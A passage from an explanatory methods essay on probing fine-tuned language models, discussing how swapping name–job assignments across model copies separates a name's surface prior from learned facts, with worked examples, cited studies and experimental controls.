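The experimenter can test this by giving 40 of her 200 people the same job in both copies and leaving them out of the probe's training. If a probe trained on the first copy is right about 90% of them in each copy, the same direction works in both. If its accuracy falls to 50% in the second, she couldn't infer anything about what the model learned from the probe's failure to reverse for Mirena. These 40 people also need balanced jobs, because a probe that uses only spelling transfers well too. Tsatsos's probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on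 one set of prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on another.

One copy's scores may also all be slightly higher than the other's. If every score in the second copy were 0.2 higher, Mirena, a nurse in the first copy, would appear to have a learned part of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and Dorock, a pilot in the first copy, would appear to have one of 0.5 instead of 0.4. These errors cancel in the average if each copy has equal numbers of nurses and pilots. Training two copies on identical biographies with different random seeds would show how much scores vary without any swap.

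### Jobs that fit the name

A more serious objection is that a model may learn a job faster if it fits the name. The prior then affects how much the model learns, and the swap can no longer separate the two. Suppose Mirena's prior is only 0.2, and the model learns 0.7 when she is a nurse but 0.3 when she is a pilot. Her scores are 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, exactly as before. The swap would still give a prior of 0.4 and a learned part of 0.5, but the prior would be twice its true value and the learned part would be the average of 0.7 and 0.3. The third copy, trained without jobs, can distinguish the two cases because Mirena would score 0.2 there instead of 0.4.

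Experiments on other kinds of learning make the objection plausible. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on reasoning problems whose premises either added to what the models had learned in pretraining or contradicted it. The models got 60% to 75% right when the premises added to it, and fine-tuning raised this to about 90%. When the premises contradicted it, accuracy was close to the 50% baseline, and fine-tuning helped only a little.

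In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with nonce words. They gave new three-token names to 30 familiar objects, 30 combinations of familiar things, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 objects designed to resemble nothing real. They showed five models that process both images and text an object with its new name, among other captioned images, and then asked the models to name an altered picture of it. All five used the new names least for the familiar objects and generally most for the wholly new ones. They often still called a chair a "chair" after the prompt had named it a "blomwich".

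The result depended on how the researchers asked. When they showed a model two pictures and asked whether the new name could apply to both, it gave familiar and new objects about the same ratings. The models accepted "blomwich" for a chair more readily than they produced it. An experimenter could likewise find a large difference between fitting and non-fitting jobs when the model writes a sentence about Mirena, but a small one when it answers yes or no.

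In that study, the new word conflicted with the object's existing name, so the result doesn't show that the spelling of "blomwich" made it harder to learn. The models also picked up the words from a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Each object had one nonce word, and some words may have suited their objects by accident. Cross-assignment would reveal this by giving the same words to different objects in a second run.

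Neither study proves that the parts interact, because a model would also get fitting facts right sooner if the parts simply added. Suppose a model answers "nurse" once the score passes 0.5 and "pilot" once it falls below −0.5. If Mirena's prior is 0.4, her score has to rise by only 0.1 for the model to answer "nurse" but fall by 0.9 for it to answer "pilot". The model would seem to learn the fitting job much faster even if every biography moved her score by the same amount. To show an interaction, a researcher has to compare how far the scores move, not just how many answers are right.

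Early in training, the interaction could even be reversed. Standard training raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.7 and "pilot" 0.3, the first update is proportional to 0.3 when Mirena is a nurse and 0.7 when she is a pilot. A surprising job therefore changes the model's answer more, at least at first, though this doesn't show how well the change carries over to new questions.

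*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives a reason to expect some interaction there. Models in the study learned new relations built on facts they already knew. How well a linear probe could read those facts before fine-tuning predicted whether the new relations would generalise, and predicted it better than the models' ability to recall the facts. What a name suggests is not quite a known fact, but if a probe can read that expectation in advance, it might be easier for a model to build on a job that fits the name.

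Zhao and colleagues found that models learned facts about real and fictional entities about equally well. This doesn't answer the objection, because they deliberately avoided facts that conflicted with existing knowledge and so couldn't compare facts that fit with facts that didn't.

### Reporting the two kinds of pair separately

The best way to answer the objection is to report results separately for fitting and non-fitting pairs of name and job. The experimenter should decide which pairs fit before training, using the original model's scores, and put names with scores near zero in a separate neutral group. If she sorted the pairs after seeing the results, she could make either group look better.

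A probe's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In her first list of 200 people, 160 have jobs that fit their names' endings and 40 don't. If the probe is right for 95% of the fitting pairs and 20% of the others, its overall accuracy is 80%, the same as if it had scored 80% on both. On a balanced list with 100 pairs of each kind, its accuracy would drop to 57.5%.

High accuracy on pairs where the job doesn't fit the name is the most convincing result, because the surface prior favors the wrong answer. If accuracy is high only on fitting pairs, the probe may be picking up the prior, or the model may have learned only the jobs that fit. Asking the model directly about people in both groups helps distinguish these explanations. If it answers as accurately about pilots named Mirena as about nurses named Mirena, the weakness is in the probe.

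A swap makes this comparison especially fair, because each name appears in a fitting pair in one copy and a non-fitting pair in the other. The experimenter can subtract each name's score in the third copy from its scores in the other two, then compare the differences. She should do this at several points during training. If non-fitting jobs are only slower to learn, the gap will close with more training. If the gap persists, she should report the learned part separately for fitting and non-fitting pairs.

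### Combining the controls

The table compares the three designs on their own.

| Design | Copies of the model | Links that can remain | Does it measure the prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 1 | Accidental links with any feature | No |
| Balancing | 1 | Accidental links with features left out of the balancing | No |
| Swapping | 2 | None across the two copies together, but each copy can have its own | Yes, if the parts add and the probe transfers |

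Matching, random assignment and swapping work better together. The experimenter can pair names that have the same number of tokens and the same last token, toss a coin to decide which member of each pair is a nurse, and reverse every pair in the second copy. Matching controls for those token features, the coin toss prevents her from choosing jobs that suit the names, and the swap balances features she overlooked. A classifier that sees only the tokens should then score about 50% within each copy. In Zhao and colleagues' material, the facts that the draw left out could serve as the second copy's training data.

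Random strings like "sjdhf" are a useful comparison group because their estimated prior in a swap should be close to zero. If it isn't, the probe's constant b or another shift that affects every score is a more likely cause than anything the strings suggest. The experimenter can then look for the same shift in her results for names. But strings that suggest no job have no fitting or non-fitting pairs, so she needs names to test whether a prior changes what the model learns.

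Even a clean reversal doesn't show what the model learned about Mirena. Her biographies as a nurse mention hospitals and patients, and those as a pilot mention airports. A probe could detect that her name occurred near medical words even if the model hadn't stored the fact that she is a nurse. Cross-assignment can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the surrounding words change along with the job. Biographies that state the job once and are otherwise identical in both copies would come closer to distinguishing them.
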